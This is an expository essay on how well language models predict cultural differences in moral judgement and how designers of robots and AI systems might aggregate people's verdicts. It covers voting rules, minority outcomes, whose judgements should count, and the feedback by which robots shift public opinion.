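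Some of these differences follow age and gender. *Age, gender, and score distributions of moral foundations* (Zakharin and Bates, 2026) surveyed 835 people in the United States and 1,659 in Britain. The oldest participants scored about 0.75 standard deviations higher than the youngest on a group of values that includes loyalty, authority and purity, and women scored higher than men on care and equality. The age groups still overlap a lot, and a randomly chosen older person would outscore a younger one only about 70 percent of the time. But the difference is systematic, so a company that treats it as random error and averages the age groups together will mispredict both.

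### Culture and language

Comparing countries is also difficult because the same questionnaire may not measure the same thing everywhere. According to *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, the original questionnaire for moral foundations worked well in Western samples, but a study of 27 countries did not support its five-part structure. Psychologists have since published a version that splits fairness into equality and proportionality, and tested it in 19 countries. People in some cultures may also avoid extreme ratings, which is partly why *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) rescales survey answers.

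*Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest test of whether language models can predict these differences. The researchers compared models' estimates with the answers that 90,802 people in 48 countries gave to the newer questionnaire. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o how the average person in each country would respond to each statement, and ran similar tests on models from Meta and Google. The full study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* as *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*.

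*Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the models overestimated overall moral concern in Western countries such as the United States and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. Their estimates were furthest from people's answers in the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. When the researchers surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries and questioned the models in the local languages, the models still underestimated the moral values of non-Western populations. A second questionnaire, based on a different theory of morality and covering 63 countries, produced the same pattern.

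This is close to the task of a judgement predictor, because the models had to forecast other people's answers. A company that relied on such forecasts in Lagos might underestimate how much people there would object to. But the statements concern broad values, such as whether everyone should comfort people going through something hard. A model could be wrong about those and still correctly predict that people dislike blocked pavements. The human participants also answered online, so they may be better educated or more globally connected than other people in their countries, and the models are several generations old.

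A designer might ask a model for its own verdict in the local language instead of a forecast of people's judgements. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) tested this with GPT-4o mini in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*. They used 13 questions from two international surveys, which ask whether acts such as dodging a fare, divorce or political violence can be justified, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). They asked the model each question ten times in each language the surveys had used, then weighted the answers for each country by the share of its respondents who had used each language. For Nigeria, the weights were 55 percent English, 28 percent Hausa, 14 percent Yoruba and 3 percent Igbo.

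The model's answers varied with the language, but they matched people's answers best in English-speaking and western European countries. Overall, the model made Western and non-Western countries look more alike than they are. It condemned fare-dodging, bribery and similar acts almost everywhere, and more harshly than people did. On subjects such as abortion and divorce, its answers stayed near the range typical of Western countries. But on political violence, its answers varied more between countries than people's did.

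Part of this failure comes from using language as a proxy for culture. Respondents in Argentina and Mexico all answered in Spanish, so the method gives both countries the same score, whatever their people think. Language also affects people's own answers. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* describes an earlier experiment in which bilingual students chose between pushing a man to his death to save others, flipping a switch for the same purpose, and doing nothing. The English group more often favoured a sacrifice, the Persian group favoured doing nothing, and the Arabic group preferred the switch. ChatGPT and Claude both chose the switch, which 34 percent of the students had chosen.

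Models' own verdicts can also differ from people's in a country that their training data cover well. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, had 21 models rate the wrongness of acts in 116 short scenarios that a representative sample of Americans had already judged. Most models were harsher than people about breaches of care and fairness, and more lenient about disloyalty, disobedience and impurity. The gap was wider for larger and more capable models, whereas Takemoto found that larger models came closer to human answers on crash dilemmas. Both results could be true if the effect of model size depends on the moral question. Kirgis calls the findings preliminary, and the human ratings come from a study published in 2015, so American opinion may have changed since.

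*EvalMORAAL* (2025) describes earlier work in which training a model on survey answers improved its fit across countries but made its estimates of moral norms in English worse. A company operating in one city could avoid that trade-off by training on local judgements alone.

### Ten people and two acts

Once a company knows how people's judgements differ, it still has to combine them into one decision. Suppose a robot can squeeze past a group on a pavement (act A) or wait for them to move on (act B). Six of the ten people affected are in a hurry and rate A +1. The other four, who are less steady on their feet, rate it −3. All ten rate B 0.

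| Rule | Act A | Act B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority preference | 6 people | 4 people | A |
| Highest mean rating | −0.6 | 0 | B |
| Least bad worst rating | −3 | 0 | B |

All three rules use the same ratings, so even perfect predictions of those ratings would not settle which rule the company should use. A majority vote does not count how strongly people feel. The mean does, but it works only if one person's −3 means the same as another's. If the four just tend to pick extreme numbers, and their −3 is equivalent to −1 on everyone else's scale, the mean for A rises to 0.2 and A wins. Minimising the worst complaint protects the four in this case, but it would also lead to B if 99 people in a hundred rated A at +1 and one rated it at −3, so one unusually irritable person could stop every robot in the city.

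### Letting models vote

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, designed a way to automate such decisions and tried it on the Moral Machine's crash dilemmas:

1. People compare pairs of outcomes. The researchers used about 18 million comparisons from 1.3 million people, or 14 each.
2. A computer learns a separate model of each person's preferences, which gives every outcome a score based on features such as the number and ages of the victims.
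3. The computer combines these into one summary model by averaging the weights people place on each feature.
4. When the car faces a dilemma, the summary model supplies the preferences of an imaginary electorate, and a voting rule picks the winner.

The researchers intended the last step only for cases in which every technical way to avoid the dilemma has failed and the law does not dictate what to do. They also proved that, for the types of model they considered, the option with the highest average score is an acceptable winner under any voting rule that treats voters alike, treats options alike, and never penalises an option for gaining support. Most common voting rules meet these conditions, so the choice between them hardly matters.

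The theorem is consistent with the pavement example, where majority vote and the mean disagree, because step 3 has already taken the mean. With scores of +1 and −3, the summary model gives A an average of −0.6, so every voting rule applied to it favours B, even though six of the ten real people prefer A. The most contestable decision is therefore made in the averaging, before any vote.

The scores also mix how much people care with how consistently they choose, a weakness familiar from inverse reinforcement learning. In the researchers' model, a person with a score of +1 for A and 0 for B picks A about 84 percent of the time, while one with −3 for A and 0 for B picks B 99.9 percent of the time. Someone who feels strongly but wavers would therefore count for less than someone who doesn't care about the stakes but follows a fixed rule.

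In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) examined how the averaging affects minorities. They imagined a majority and a minority, each with its own shared weights, and calculated how often the minority gets its way when the two groups disagree. Applying their formula to a minority of 30 percent gives the following results.

| Share of choices on which the groups disagree | Share of those disputes that the minority wins |
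|---|---|
| One third | 28% |
| Half | 26% |
| Two thirds | 21% |
| Five sixths | 13% |

The minority always wins less than its 30 percent share, and it does worst when its views are most distinctive. Feffer and colleagues argue that the problem persists when views vary within each group, as they do in real groups.

Strategic answers make the minority's position worse because, whatever weights the minority reports, the majority can exaggerate its own until the average matches its true preferences. Feffer and colleagues show that if both groups answer strategically and their answers eventually stop changing, the majority wins every dispute. If the groups are close in size and nearly opposite in their views, the answers may never settle. Ordinary pedestrians probably wouldn't bother to exaggerate, but a delivery company or a campaign against robots could organise its supporters to do so.

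The alternatives also have faults. Taking the median weight on each feature makes exaggeration pointless, but in this model the majority then wins every dispute, even when everyone is honest. Following one randomly chosen person rewards honesty and gives the minority a chance of deciding that is proportional to its size. But a robot that chose a new person at each encounter would squeeze past some groups and wait for others, and pedestrians would not know which to expect. Feffer and colleagues conclude that a better formula is not enough, and that people with conflicting values may also need ways to debate and reconcile them.

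### Whose judgements should count

The choice of population can matter more than the rule. Suppose 2 percent of a city's residents use wheelchairs, and 90 percent of them would condemn a robot for not giving way on a narrow pavement, compared with 10 percent of everyone else. About 12 percent of the whole city would condemn it, so a rule with a 20 percent limit would allow the robot's behaviour. If the only person present is a wheelchair user and the rule counts only those present, the predicted chance of condemnation is 90 percent, and the same rule would forbid it.

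The people present have the strongest claim, because they bear the consequences. But they are few, they may have an interest in the outcome, and some may object for bad reasons, such as disliking the person the robot is making room for. Local people can settle questions of custom, such as which side to pass on, and they will have to live with the answer, but most of them may know little about using a wheelchair. People across the country or the world are less likely to share a local prejudice, but most of them have never seen the pavement where the robot is operating.

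These groups could decide different questions. The wider public could set limits that local opinion cannot override, such as a ban on racial discrimination. Residents could decide questions of manners within those limits. When an action puts someone at physical risk, the robot could give most weight to the predicted judgements of people in that person's position. The company would then need to survey wheelchair users separately, because a random sample of 500 residents would include only about ten.

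### Why approval does not make an act right

Noothigattu and colleagues cite a suggestion that combining many people's moral views may give better results than any individual's, because individual mistakes cancel out. Mistakes cancel out only when people make them independently, so combining views doesn't correct a mistake that most people share.

In the late 1950s, the overwhelming majority of Americans disapproved of marriage between black and white people, and about half the states banned it. A well-calibrated judgement predictor would have predicted this disapproval, and an automated letting agent that acted on the prediction would have refused to let homes to interracial married couples. Better data would not have prevented this, because the prediction was already correct.

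The prediction was descriptive, so it could not by itself establish that turning the couples away was right. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) makes this objection to the Moral Machine. It gives the example of a culture that assigns less value to members of a minority, and points out that people may base their preferences on personal desires and prejudices. It argues that aggregating preferences doesn't help because preferences are facts, and moving directly from facts to an ethical conclusion risks the naturalistic fallacy.

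A defender of prediction can reply that engineers share the prejudices of their time too. An engineer in 1958 who ignored public opinion would have had to rely on another opinion, probably her own. That is a good argument against letting engineers decide alone, but it doesn't show that the public is right. Designers who accept both points can still use predictions in several ways without treating public approval as proof that an action is right.

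The most modest approach is to treat predicted judgements as one input among several, or as a constraint that rules out widely condemned acts. The machine then has to predict only the verdicts people would give today, and surveys can supply the data. Such a constraint would stop most of the rudeness and recklessness described so far. It would not have helped the couples looking for a home, because most people condemned letting them have one. The constraint therefore needs exceptions that do not depend on opinion.

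Another approach is to predict what the philosopher John Rawls called considered judgements, roughly those people make when they know the facts, are calm, and have nothing to gain from the answer. Such data are scarce, but a company could collect them by showing people a full recording, letting them hear from a wheelchair user and a courier, and asking for a verdict the next day. This should reduce much of the noise and supply much of the missing information. It is less certain to remove prejudice, since many calm, well-informed people defended segregation. If a company excluded such people's answers as insufficiently considered, it would be using its own moral view to select the data.

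Ideal observer theories go further and base moral judgement on what a fully informed, impartial and consistent judge would approve of. No such judge exists to survey, but a model could estimate its verdicts by extrapolating from how people's answers change as they learn more. If the share of people who condemn an act falls from 40 to 30 percent after one round of information and to 25 percent after a second, the model might predict that it would level off at 20 percent. But new information could change everyone's mind, and no survey could check the final figure. Designers would also have to define "impartial", which is partly a moral question.

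Contractualists would have the machine predict the outcome of a fair negotiation between the people affected. Researchers can collect some of the data for this by asking people what they need and watching them negotiate. The approach handles the case of the interracial couple well if the couple are included in the imagined negotiation, because they would never have agreed to a rule that kept them out. It is less helpful for those who can't negotiate. A cat like Kit Kat has interests but can't agree to anything, so somebody has to decide whether anyone bargains for it.

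In a hybrid system, explicit principles set out what matters and people defend them by argument, while the machine predicts the facts needed to apply them. Suppose the principle is that a robot may not make someone give up their place on the pavement without their consent. The machine then has to predict whether a particular wheelchair user would agree to back up, not whether the public thinks consent matters, and it can check its prediction by asking her. Of the approaches that can resist a prejudiced majority, this one needs the most readily available data, and the Delphi team has built a limited version. Its weakness is that people who disagree about acts will also disagree about which principles to choose, although a published principle at least gives them something definite to dispute.

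### When predictions change what they predict

All these approaches treat people's judgements as already formed before the machine acts. But people learn what is normal partly by watching what happens around them, and a large fleet of robots will be part of what they see.

Suppose a company's robots wait for pedestrians wherever its predictor finds that most people would condemn them for pushing past. In one town 52 percent would condemn it, so the robots wait. In another only 48 percent would, so the robots push past. If a tenth of the people who disagree with the robots' behaviour come to accept it within a year, condemnation rises to 56.8 percent in the first town and falls to 43.2 percent in the second. The gap between the towns grows from four percentage points to nearly 14. If the company then retrained the predictor, it would look accurate in both towns, even though the robots had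 caused most of the gap.

A model's advice can shift people's judgements more directly. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* cites research by Krügel and colleagues suggesting that ChatGPT's advice may influence how users think about moral questions without their noticing. Vicario and colleagues worry that a model could sway the opinions of a language's speakers if its moral position differs from theirs. If the model also understates differences between countries, as GPT-4o mini did, people who follow its advice may become more alike in their judgements. The model would then look better at predicting those judgements in a later survey.

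Changes in moral judgement can be for the better. Most Americans disapproved of interracial marriage in the 1950s and the overwhelming majority now approve, and machines that enforced the older view might have slowed that change. Designers shouldn't try to keep opinion fixed, but they can measure how much their own systems change it. A company could introduce robots in some districts, chosen at random, a year before others and ask residents of both to judge the same recordings. The recordings should include acts that the robots no longer perform, so that people can still say whether they would prefer them. Researchers should also ask people who have stopped objecting whether they changed their minds or gave up.
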